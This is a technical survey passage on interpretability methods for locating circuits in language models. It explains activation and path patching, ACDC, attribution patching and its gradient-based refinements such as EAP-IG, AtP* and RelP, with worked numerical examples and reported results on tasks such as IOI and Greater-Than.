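Gaussian noise raises the same concern. The researcher corrupts the input by adding large random numbers to the embeddings of the key words, then restores clean activations as in any denoising experiment. Kevin Meng and others had used this method to locate factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and found that the effects of restoring MLP layers were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. Noise produced a clear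 peak around layer 16, but swapping in another landmark, such as the Colosseum, did not. The highest effects under noise were two to five times as large as those under swapping. Noise does not always exaggerate effects, though, and in some arithmetic tasks with GPT-J, swapping tokens gave the sharper peak.

On the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda found that the name movers placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name in clean runs. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" preserved this pattern with the two names exchanged, whereas noise split the attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the earlier heads that steer the name movers recovered the full difference between the two logits after token replacement, but only 49% of it after noise. One head in the first layer, which helps with the task on clean prompts, appeared to do harm under noise.

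Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it supports their recommendation to replace words with similar ones and use noise only when no suitable replacement exists.

In a more recent comparison with less worrying results, Li and Subramani removed whole circuits for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They first zeroed the circuits' components and then substituted averages instead. At their main setting, the accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP layers, and of 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of neurons. These results are compatible with Li and Janson's because Li and Subramani chose the components in advance with paired scores and removed many at once. Their experiment therefore measures total damage rather than the ranking of individual components, for which the choice between zero and other values still matters.

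### Combining positions and examples

Researchers combine a node's scores over a dataset because its score on one input is of limited interest. Marks and colleagues do this in two ways. If all examples follow a template, such as "The girl that the teacher sees", they treat the same feature at different positions as different nodes and average each node's effect over the examples. The same feature then has separate scores at "girl" and "sees". In ordinary text, the fifth word has no consistent role across examples, so they add up a feature's effects over all positions in each example and then average the sums.

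Adding a feature's effects over positions loses information. A feature with an effect of 3 at one position and −3 at another has a total of 0, so the circuit omits it even though it matters at both. A feature with an effect of 0.5 at each of ten positions has a total of 5, and outranks one with an effect of 4 at a single position.

Averaging over examples can also cancel effects. In the table of features above, the plural feature has a paired score of 2. If "The teachers" is the clean input instead and m stays the same, the score is −2, so a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of pair would average 0. Marks and colleagues avoid this in their agreement pairs by defining m for each pair as the log probability of the verb that fits the patch input minus that of the verb that fits the clean input. Swapping the inputs then also flips the sign of m, so both scores are 2.

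Combining examples also favours the features they have in common. In SAE experiments on the IOI task, Li and Subramani selected the highest-scoring features in each sentence and kept the 256 that appeared in at least half of the selections. Zeroing these 256 left the model's accuracy at 100%, but zeroing each sentence's own top 10% of scored features lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the name differ between sentences.

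Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much edge rankings depend on how scores are combined across positions, again with IOI and GPT-2 small. To test for cancellation, they ranked the edges once by adding absolute scores and once by letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used the same method on different subsets of the data. To test whether many small effects can outweigh a large one, they compared ranking by the sum of absolute scores with ranking by the largest absolute score at any position. The top 1% differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between data subsets.

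### Circuits that keep positions apart

Haklay and colleagues therefore developed position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the connections through which attention moves information between positions. For a head at one position, they take a single query, key or value vector from the patch input and recompute the head's output with only that vector changed. They then estimate the connection's effect by multiplying the change in output by the gradient of m.

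Examples still differ in length, which Haklay and colleagues handle with a schema, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every example. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" might be the subject span, and in another sentence "Black Plague" would fill the same span with two words. They add up the scores of all edges between the same two spans in each example, then average these sums over the examples.

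They tested the method on IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, and on IOI and Winobias in Llama-3-8B, using 500 examples to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. In all four cases, position-aware circuits reproduced the model's predictions with far fewer edges than circuits that ignore position, and with orders of magnitude fewer on Greater-Than. Part of this advantage follows from the definition, because a circuit that ignores position has to include an edge at every position even if the edge matters at only one.

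A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could write the schemas and apply them to the examples. The resulting circuits were about as good as those from human-written schemas, provided Claude also received information about which tokens most affected the studied model's output. Without that information, it put all four digits of the starting year in Greater-Than into one span. The human schema separated the first two digits from the last two, which the studied model has to compare, and circuits from the undivided span performed worse at small sizes. Scores within a span are still added together, so a span that is too broad brings back the cancellation the method was meant to remove.

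## The indirect effect of one connection (from 2022)

Every later head and MLP layer can read a head's output. A node score combines the effects through all of them, so it doesn't show which ones pass the effect on.

In the small example with a = x, b = 3a + x and m = 2a + b, node a scored −5 and node b scored −4. Now take a different model:

a = x

b = 4x

m = 5a + b

With x = 1 as the clean input and x = 0 as the patch input, setting a to 0 lowers m by 5 and setting b to 0 lowers it by 4. These node scores are the same as before, even though b no longer reads a. More than half of a's effect passes through b in the original model, and none of it does in the new one. To tell the two models apart, a researcher has to patch the connection from a to b.

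### Effects along chosen paths

This idea also comes from causal inference. Pearl defined effects along selected paths in 2001, and *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows when experiments can measure them. Its example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. All of these except the headaches affect survival directly. A doctor who suspects that AZT and antibiotics interact badly might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Neither the natural direct effect nor the natural indirect effect measures this, because the doctor wants to block only the route through antibiotics.

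To define a path-specific effect, choose the edges along which the change may travel. Suppose a variable V is computed as f(P, Q), where P are the parents connected to V by chosen edges and Q are its other parents. Replace the function with

V = f(P, Q*)

where Q* is the value Q has under the reference treatment, here no AZT. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the treatment in this modified model. Choosing only the edge from AZT to survival gives the natural direct effect, and choosing every edge except that one gives the natural indirect effect.

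The antibiotics question involves two values of pneumonia at once. Survival depends on the pneumonia the patient has with AZT, while the antibiotics depend on the pneumonia he would have had without it. Avin and colleagues proved that even controlled experiments cannot determine such an effect. Experiments can determine the corresponding effect for painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. In a neural network, a researcher can determine both kinds of effect by computing the two values in separate runs and passing each to a different component.

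### Freezing the MLP layers in factual recall

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which used Gaussian noise to locate factual recall in GPT-2 XL, applied a path-specific effect to the model. On 1,000 factual statements, the model gave the correct word an average probability of 27.0%. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings reduced this to about 8.5%, and the reported average total effect was 18.6 percentage points.

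They then restored clean activations in the noisy run. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring single MLP or attention outputs had almost no effect, so they restored these in groups of ten neighbouring layers. At the same token, the best group of MLP layers recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

The 8.7 points could arise because later MLP layers process the restored vector at that token, or because attention heads might carry it to the last position without further processing. To separate these possibilities, Meng and colleagues recorded the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in the noisy run. They then restored the clean stream at one layer, as before, but held the later MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Any remaining effect had to travel along paths that avoided those MLPs.

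With the MLPs frozen, restoring the stream in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring it in higher layers had almost the same effect as before. Freezing the attention layers instead did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers are essential for recalling a fact.

The group's next paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), repeated the experiment on GPT-J. Ordinary tracing gave high scores to attention in the earliest layers at the subject's last token, but freezing attention suggested that it was not an important mediator of recall. Freezing the MLPs again removed much of the effect. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the comparison on Gemma-2-2B, found the largest gap between freezing MLPs and freezing attention in layers 3 to 10, and chose those layers for editing facts.

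This method freezes all the MLPs at one token together, so it identifies a type of layer but not which MLP uses the restored vector. It also has the drawbacks of Gaussian noise, and the frozen runs combine a clean stream with noisy MLP outputs, a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run.

### Patching a single edge

An edge has an upstream node u and a downstream node d that reads it. Marks and colleagues define the effect of the edge by an intervention that takes three runs:

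1. Run the model on x_patch and store the value of u, called u_patch.
2. Run it on x_clean with u set to u_patch, and record the value that d takes, called d*.
3. Run it on x_clean again with u at its clean value and d set to d*, and record m.

The score of the edge is the change in the metric:

IE(u → d) = m(x_clean | do(d = d*)) − m(x_clean)

where d* = d(x_clean | do(u = u_patch)). The 2024 preprint omits the subtraction of m(x_clean) from the exact formula, but without it the result would be a value of the metric and not an effect.

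In the third run, every node other than d that reads u directly receives u's clean value. The model recomputes all nodes after d, including any that also read u. The value d* usually differs from the value d has on the patch input, because d* includes only the change that comes from u.

If other nodes lie between u and d, patching u in the second run also changes those nodes, so d* includes the effect of every path from u to d. To measure the direct edge alone, the researcher has to hold the intermediate nodes at their clean values during that run.

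In the original small example, a lies between x and b. If a can change when x drops to 0, b falls from 4 to 0 and the score is −4. If a stays at 1, b falls only to 3 and the direct edge's score is −1. The full list of direct edges follows.

| Edge | Value recorded in the second run | m in the third run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x → a | a = 0 | 1 | −5 |
| x → b, with a held at 1 | b = 3 | 5 | −1 |
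| a → b | b = 1 | 3 | −3 |
| a → m, with b held at 4 | m = 4 | 4 | −2 |
| b → m | m = 2 | 2 | −4 |

The scores of the two edges leaving node a add up to −5, which is a's node score, and those of the two edges entering node b add up to −4, which is b's. The scores of the two edges entering m add up to −6, the total effect, whereas the node scores added up to −9. In the alternative model from the start of this section, the edge from a to b scores 0 and the edge from a to m scores −5.

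These sums may not hold in a nonlinear model. For example, suppose d is the maximum of two upstream values, both of which are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the patch input. Patching either edge alone leaves d at 1, so each edge scores 0, but patching both lowers d to 0.

### A graph without residual-stream nodes

In a transformer, a researcher can often skip the second run and calculate the input to d directly. If the nodes are heads and MLP layers, the stream that d reads is the embedding e plus the outputs of all earlier components:

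s = e + Σ u_i

Holding all intermediate components at their clean values leaves only u's term to change, so

d* = d(s + u_patch − u_clean)

The researcher adds the difference only to d's input, at the position where u writes, then recomputes the normalisation before d and d itself.

This is why the graph has an edge from every component to every later component but no node for the stream. If the stream after each layer were a node, a head in layer 2 could influence a head in layer 7 only through the stream nodes in between. Each stream node would also contain the outputs of all other earlier components at that position, so patching it would change many signals at once. Without stream nodes, each edge has one sender and one receiver. However, the number of edges grows with the square of the number of components, so doubling the layers roughly quadruples the edges. Circuits built from SAE features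 do include stream nodes, and they need a correction for paths through attention and MLP layers.

### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced a version of edge patching called path patching and used it to find the circuit for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Their original inputs were IOI sentences, which name two people and repeat one of the names. The replacement inputs had three unrelated names in those positions. To measure the influence of one head on a set of receivers, they made four forward passes:

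1. Run the replacement sentence and store all activations.
2. Run the original sentence and store all activations.
3. Run the original sentence with the sending head's output replaced and all other heads held at their original outputs. Recompute the MLPs and normalisation, and record what the receivers would get as input.
4. Run the original sentence with these recorded inputs given to the receivers. Recompute everything after them and measure the difference between the logits of the two names.

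They averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. A receiver could be the final state of the stream or the query, key or value input of a head. They first found the heads that directly affected the output, then made those heads the receivers and searched again. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Receiver | Heads found | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Final stream | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the correct name to the output |
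| Final stream | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the correct name |
| Queries of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer attention away from the repeated name |
| Values of 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Keys of 5.5 and 6.9 | 2.2, 4.11 | Record which token came just before |

Measuring effects through keys and values separately can reveal opposing effects that a node score would combine. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, for example, affect the four heads in layers 7 and 8 through both the keys and the values of those four heads, but the two effects have opposite signs. A node score for head 0.1 or 3.0 could therefore be small even if both connections were strong.

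"Direct" has a looser meaning in this study than in the three-run procedure. Wang and colleagues froze the other heads but recomputed the MLPs, so an edge from head 7.3 to head 9.9 includes any processing by the MLPs between them. This fits their graph, in which only heads are nodes. The model still performed well when any single MLP after the first layer was removed, but it could not do the task when all of them were removed. The circuit therefore shows which heads influence each other but not what the MLPs contribute to that influence.

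Path patching changes the activations after the receiver, and its effect on the output depends on these changes. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes path patching as leaving the rest of the network untouched, but that is true only of the researcher's direct intervention.

### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single edges to any set of paths from input to output. Suppose a network has two layers, f₀ and f₁, and each adds its output to the stream:

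G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. Giving each copy its own name turns the equation into

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If f₁ does not use f₀'s output, replacing x₃ with another input should not change the result. A set of edges cannot always express this kind of claim, because two paths can share an edge even when only one of them matters. But the number of paths doubles with each added layer. GPT-2 small has 24 layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately, and so has about 16.8 million paths even before separating heads and token positions.

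To test a claim about which paths matter, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the original input x_r to those paths and a different input x_c to all the others. They call the average change in the output the average unexplained effect (AUE), and compare it with the average total effect (ATE) of replacing the input on every path:

proportion explained = 1 − AUE / ATE

They applied this to induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model with such heads can predict "athan". In the simplest explanation, a head in an earlier layer records at "athan" that the previous token was "N". The induction head then uses the current "N" as its query, matches it to that record and copies "athan".

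The researchers tested this explanation in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Here, 0% meant that the explanation did no better than corrupting every path through the two induction heads, and 100% meant that the loss on every token stayed the same.

| Paths the explanation treats as important | Simplest version | After adding paths |
|---|---|---|
| To the values | 64.1% | 86.2% |
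| To the queries | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| To the keys | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The added paths run through first-layer heads that attend to the same token they write to. These heads pass on a transformed copy of the token, which the induction heads can read along with the original. For the keys, the researchers also removed the paths from tokens earlier than the previous one. The small gain suggested that those earlier tokens contain useful information.

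The simplest explanation therefore includes real connections but accounts for little of what the induction heads do on ordinary text. The test is strict because it adds up the absolute changes in loss, so improvements on some tokens can't cancel damage on others. An average can still hide a large failure on a few inputs, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the largest unexplained effect when rare failures matter.

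### Automated search with ACDC

Path patching still requires a person to choose the receivers at each step. Conmy and colleagues automated this with Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC). ACDC starts with the full graph G and removes edges to produce a subgraph H. A removed edge carries its sender's activation from the corrupted input. To compare H with the full model, ACDC uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and increases as they become more different.

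The algorithm has four steps:

1. Set H equal to G and order the nodes from output to input.
2. At the current node, remove one incoming edge temporarily to get H_new.
3. Remove the edge permanently if D_KL(G‖H_new) − D_KL(G‖H) < τ, where τ is a threshold chosen in advance. Otherwise put it back.
4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

ACDC therefore tests each edge in a model from which it may already have removed thousands of others, while the edge score from the three-run procedure measures the effect of one edge in an otherwise clean model. If d is the maximum of two inputs and they are equal, ACDC removes the first edge it tests, because the other still supplies the value. It then keeps the other edge if losing it makes enough difference. The circuit then contains only one of two equivalent edges, and which one depends on the order of testing. In one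 experiment, on induction, Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected the result.

The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but it limits the total only loosely. The divergence starts at zero and each removal adds less than τ, so after n removals it can be anything below nτ. With τ = 0.01 and 30,000 removed edges, that limit is 300, which is too high to be useful. Researchers therefore have to try several thresholds and check the divergence of each resulting circuit.

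Conmy and colleagues compared the edges ACDC selected with circuits people had found by hand for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, a task in which a model completes the documentation of a Python function. They varied the threshold and measured how well the method separated edges inside each published circuit from edges outside it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | KL divergence, corrupted activations | Task's own metric, corrupted activations | KL divergence, zeros |
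|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |

Corrupted activations worked better than zeros on all three tasks, but worse on two tiny transformers that researchers had built to carry out known algorithms. ACDC recovered the circuits of these transformers perfectly with zeros at any positive threshold, but did poorly with corrupted activations. The published circuits for GPT-2 small are an imperfect standard, since the people who found them may have included unnecessary edges and missed important ones.

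ACDC tends to miss heads that work against the correct answer (negative heads), such as 10.7 and 11.10 in the IOI circuit. If the metric is the difference between the two logits, removing such a head improves the score, so ACDC removes it. With KL divergence, any change in the output counts against the removal, but ACDC still recovered these heads only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues claim only that ACDC recovers most of a circuit, and they list the missing negative heads among its limitations. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) makes the stronger claim that ACDC rediscovered complete circuits for IOI and Greater-Than.

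They also tried changing the rule so that ACDC would match the full model's logit difference instead of maximising it, but this was unstable. In one run on IOI, the subgraph's logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0, compared with about 3.56 for the full model. Whether ACDC kept a component then depended on whether the subgraph's logit difference was above or below the target when that component was tested.

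Each test requires a forward pass over all the prompts, so testing the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small can require 32,000 passes for a single threshold. SAE features require far more computation. Two neighbouring sites with 32,768 features each have more than a billion possible pairs. Most features are inactive on any given input, but testing the remaining pairs one at a time still takes so much computation that Marks and colleagues estimate the effects with gradients.

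## Estimating indirect effects with gradients (from 2023)

Exact patching needs a separate forward pass to measure the indirect effect of each node or edge, whereas gradients give estimates for all of them from a handful of passes. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, when it reads 1,024 tokens and each neuron has its own node at each position. Patching every node would take 2.7 billion forward passes for one pair of inputs and 270 billion for a dataset of 100 pairs.

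### Attribution patching

Take one node a and write F(a′) = m(x_clean | do(a = a′)) for the metric as a function of the value the researcher gives that node. A Taylor expansion describes F near the clean value:

F(a_patch) = F(a_clean) + ∇F(a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean) + higher-order terms

Giving the node the value it already has changes nothing, so F(a_clean) is the unaltered metric m(x_clean). Subtracting it from both sides and dropping the higher-order terms leaves

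IE ≈ ∇_a m(x_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Neel Nanda proposed this estimate for language models and called it attribution patching. Researchers had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to prune.

Estimating the effects for the whole graph takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes, one on each input, give a_clean and a_patch for every node. The backward pass starts from the metric m on the clean run and gives every gradient, because backpropagation computes the derivative of m with respect to each activation as it moves from the output to the input. If the replacement value is zero, there is no second input, so one forward pass is enough.

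In the earlier example, with a = x, b = 3a + x and m = 2a + b, the derivative of m with respect to a is 2 + 3 = 5, where the 3 comes from the path through b. Patching lowers a by 1, so the estimate is −5, which equals the exact indirect effect. Attribution patching includes the changes in later nodes, as exact patching does, but it assumes that they all respond linearly.

### Scoring edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from u to v, the estimate is

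IE(u → v) ≈ (u_patch − u_clean) · ∇_v_in m(x_clean)

where v_in is the input that v reads from the residual stream. That input is a sum to which u contributes one term. The derivative of m with respect to one term of a sum equals the derivative with respect to the sum, so every edge into v uses the same gradient, and the backward pass has already computed it.

The node estimate for u uses the gradient with respect to u's output, which is the sum of the gradients at all the places that read it. The estimates for the edges leaving u therefore add up exactly to the estimate for u, even in a nonlinear model. Exact edge scores need not add up to the exact node score, so this equality comes from the approximation and is not evidence of its accuracy.

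Syed and colleagues averaged the absolute edge scores over many pairs and kept the k highest-scoring edges. They then measured how well these edges recovered the published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. ACDC with KL divergence did better on Docstring, but EAP did better on IOI and Greater-Than. EAP's better results were surprising because ACDC measures the effect of patching each edge, while EAP only estimates it.

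Accurate estimates do not explain the success. On Docstring, where the model is small enough to patch every edge, Syed and colleagues found an R² of only 0.27 between the estimated and exact effects. They took the best-fitting line's slope of 0.531 as a sign that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But a correlation this weak would produce a slope of about 0.52 even if the two sets of scores had the same spread, so the slope is poor evidence that EAP generally doubles effects.

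Gradients clearly overestimated the effects of some individual edges. For the outliers that Syed and colleagues examined, the metric changed quickly as they began to move the edge's value towards the corrupted one, then levelled off, which the gradient at the starting point does not reflect. All these edges came from the embeddings, and they suspect that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model.

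Recovering a circuit only requires the edges inside it to score higher than most of those outside, so rough estimates can be good enough. On Docstring, running EAP and then ACDC on the remaining edges gave better results than EAP alone, and Syed and colleagues recommend this combination.

### When the gradient is zero

A zero gradient can hide a real effect. Suppose the metric rises with a node's activation up to 1 and then stays flat:

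m(a) = min(a, 1)

If the clean value is 3 and the patch value is 0, patching lowers m from 1 to 0. But the gradient of m at 3 is zero, so attribution patching gives the node a score of zero. If the values are swapped, the gradient at 0 is 1 and the estimate is 3, three times the exact effect.

| Clean value | Patch value | Exact effect | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
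| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 |

The metric can cause the same problem for the entire graph. KL divergence, which worked well with ACDC, is at its minimum of zero before any patching, so its gradient with respect to every activation is also zero. Attribution patching therefore cannot use it, and Syed and colleagues used task-specific metrics instead, such as logit difference.

### Integrated gradients

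Integrated gradients, a method Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues devised in 2017 to score a network's inputs, replaces the gradient at one point with an average over several. Marks and colleagues apply it to nodes:

IE ≈ (1/N) Σ_α ∇_a m(x_clean | do(a = α a_clean + (1 − α) a_patch)) · (a_patch − a_clean)

They use N = 10, with α = 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9. The factor 1/N averages the ten gradients. The points start at the patch value and stop one step short of the clean value, so the formula omits the gradient at the clean value, which is the one attribution patching uses.

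In the example with a clean value of 3 and a patch value of 0, the ten points are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The gradient is 1 at the first four points and 0 at the other six. The average gradient is 0.4, and multiplying it by −3 gives −1.2, close to the exact effect of −1. For a single node, the estimate approaches the exact effect as N grows, because adding up a function's slope along a line gives its total change.

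Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact patching for SAE features and errors. Attribution patching was accurate in most of the model, but underestimated effects in the MLP of layer 0 and in the residual stream of the early layers. Integrated gradients were significantly more accurate there, so Marks and colleagues used them for their circuits. Ranking nodes by plain attribution patching would therefore tend to leave out the early steps of a computation.

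The extra accuracy takes more compute in deep models. To interpolate a node in layer 2, a researcher has to set its value and run everything after it, which also changes the nodes in layer 3. The researcher can't use the same run to interpolate a layer 3 node, because that calculation requires everything before the node to stay clean. Only nodes that do not depend on each other can share runs, so the compute required grows with both N and the number of steps the model has to compute in sequence.

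Counting the embeddings, Pythia-70M has 13 such steps, because each of its 6 parallel blocks has one step for attention and the MLP together and another for the residual stream after them. With ten points per step, this takes 130 forward and backward passes. Gemma-2-2B has 26 sequential blocks with three steps each, so it takes 780 passes without the embeddings. Both need far fewer passes than patching hundreds of thousands of features one at a time.

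Sharing runs can also introduce an error. Suppose m = f₁f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are features at the same site that both fall from 1 to 0. Patching either one alone lowers m by 1. But if a researcher interpolates both together, each feature's gradient shrinks as the other falls, so each gets a score of about −0.5, half of their joint effect. Attribution patching would give the correct −1 for each, so integrated gradients are not always more accurate.

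### Interpolating the input

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoid the dependence on depth with a method called EAP-IG. They blend the embeddings of the two inputs and run the whole model on each blend:

z_k = z_patch + (k/N)(z_clean − z_patch), for k = 1, …, N

IE(u → v) ≈ (u_patch − u_clean) · (1/N) Σ_k ∇_v_in m(z_k)

Here z_clean and z_patch are the embeddings of all tokens in the clean and patch inputs. Marks and colleagues interpolate the activation of the node they are scoring and leave everything before it at its clean value. Hanna and colleagues interpolate the embeddings, which changes all node activations at once, so one set of runs is enough to score every edge. They use N = 5, which takes six forward and five backward passes regardless of the model's depth. Hanna and colleagues report that interpolating activations gives similar performance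 but is slower.

EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the output on a blended input differs from the clean output and the gradient is no longer zero.

Using more steps does not generally bring EAP-IG closer to the exact effect of an edge. Exact patching changes one edge in an otherwise clean run, while EAP-IG averages gradients from runs in which every other node has changed too. The blended embeddings may also be the kind of abnormal inputs that Syed and colleagues suspected had caused their outliers.

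This fits the mixed results Hanna and colleagues got when they compared both methods with exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's estimated edge scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact scores on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and the difference between the two methods' errors was tiny compared with the errors themselves. Correlation ignores scale, so estimates can correlate highly with the exact scores and still be much too large or too small.

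EAP's ranking of the full set of edges was also closer to exact patching's than EAP-IG's was, but most edges have almost no effect, so their order is irrelevant to a circuit. Among the 50 or so highest-scoring edges, EAP-IG generally agreed better with exact patching. On subject-verb agreement, EAP ranked an essential edge too low, the one from the embeddings to the MLP in layer 0, and circuits without it failed to reproduce the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues found underestimates in the same part of Pythia and Gemma.

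### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives, which are nodes with large effects that attribution patching ranks low. Their procedure uses attribution patching to make a shortlist, then patches each node on it to measure its effect exactly. False negatives are more serious than false positives here because the procedure never tests a node left off the shortlist, while a false positive only adds one unnecessary forward pass.

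Many of the missed nodes were the queries and keys of attention heads. A head converts its scores for earlier tokens into weights with a softmax, which is nearly flat when one token receives almost all the attention. For example, if a token's score is 10 higher than its only competitor's, its weight is 0.99995. If patching its key lowers the score by 12, the weight falls by 0.88 to 0.12, but the gradient at the clean value predicts a drop of only 0.0005.

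To fix this, Kramár and colleagues calculate the new attention weights exactly and use a gradient only for what follows:

IE ≈ (attention weights after the patch − clean attention weights) · ∇_weights m(x_clean)

For queries, they combine the patched queries with the clean keys and recompute the softmax. Keys are harder because one key affects the attention weights at every later position, and treating each key separately would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. They reduce this to the square by using the fact that when one token's score changes, the weights on the other tokens keep their proportions, so the new weight on that token determines the rest. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

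The other cause of false negatives is cancellation. A node may raise the metric by 10 through its direct path to the output and lower it by 9 through a later layer, so its exact effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the effect through the later layer by 10%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which makes the node look a tenth as important as it is.

Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. They add up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divide by L − 1, where L is the number of layers, because a node's estimate is zero when its own layer is dropped. Suppose the model in the example has 24 layers and the entire −9.9 passes through one of them. Dropping that layer gives 10, dropping the node's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 gives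 0.1. The score is then (10 + 22 × 0.1)/23, or about 0.53. This is about half the exact effect, but it is five times the original estimate and may be enough to put the node on the shortlist.

They checked the explanation by dividing the direct effect by the total effect for the three worst neuron false negatives that GradDrop corrected. Two had high ratios, 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between paths through later layers.

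AtP\* is attribution patching with both corrections. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using pairs such as "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain" and "City: Beijing, Country: China". They counted the forward passes each method needed to find and verify the nodes with the largest exact effects. Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives, including patching nodes in blocks and patching random subsets, and AtP\* did better still. The methods were only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated sentences.

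GradDrop helps less over a dataset than on a single pair of inputs, because paths that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP\* for a single pair. For datasets, they recommend using only the attention correction to score heads, and plain attribution patching to score neurons.

No correction guarantees a complete shortlist, so they also propose a way to check what it leaves out. They patch random subsets of the remaining nodes and compare the average effect of subsets with and without a given node. From these differences they calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect the shortlist has missed. They assume that the effects of nodes patched together roughly add up.

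The tests measured whether the methods ranked nodes correctly, so they provide no evidence that the estimated sizes of the effects are correct. They also covered only small components. Nanda had suggested that attribution patching would be less reliable for whole layers or the residual stream, where patching makes a larger change.

### Replacing the gradient with relevance rules

Relevance patching (RelP) targets these larger components. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but change the backward pass:

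IE ≈ ρ · (a_patch − a_clean)

The coefficient ρ replaces the gradient. It comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that uses fixed rules to distribute a network's output backwards among its components. The rules aim to keep the total credit the same at each layer. Researchers implement several of them by treating part of a calculation as a constant during the backward pass. The forward pass stays the same, and RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching.

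Normalisation shows why this can help. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, normalisation divides it by its length, and m is the first coordinate of the result. The clean vector is (10, 0) and the patch vector is (0, 10), so patching the stream lowers m from 1 to 0. At the clean vector, a small change in the first coordinate changes the length by the same proportion, so m stays the same. A small change in the second coordinate has no first-order effect on m either. The gradient is therefore zero, and attribution patching misses the whole effect. RelP holds the length constant at 10 and gets the correct effect, (0 − 10)/10 = −1. Nanda had recommended treating normalisation the same way in attribution patching, since clean and patched vectors tend to have similar lengths but may point in different directions.

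The rule for activation functions is less precise. GELU, the nonlinearity in GPT-2's MLPs, multiplies its input x by a number Φ(x) between 0 and 1, and RelP treats Φ(x) as a constant. This is exact when x is replaced with zero, but for paired inputs the accuracy depends on the values. If x changes from 1 to 0, the output falls by 0.84, as RelP predicts, while the gradient predicts 1.08. If x changes from 1 to −1, the output falls by 1.00, but RelP predicts 1.68 and the gradient 2.17.

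Some newer models, including Gemma 2, multiply two activations in their MLPs. If the activations are 3 and 4 and both drop to zero, the product falls by 12, but adding the two gradient estimates gives 24. RelP halves the gradients through the product, which brings the total to 12.

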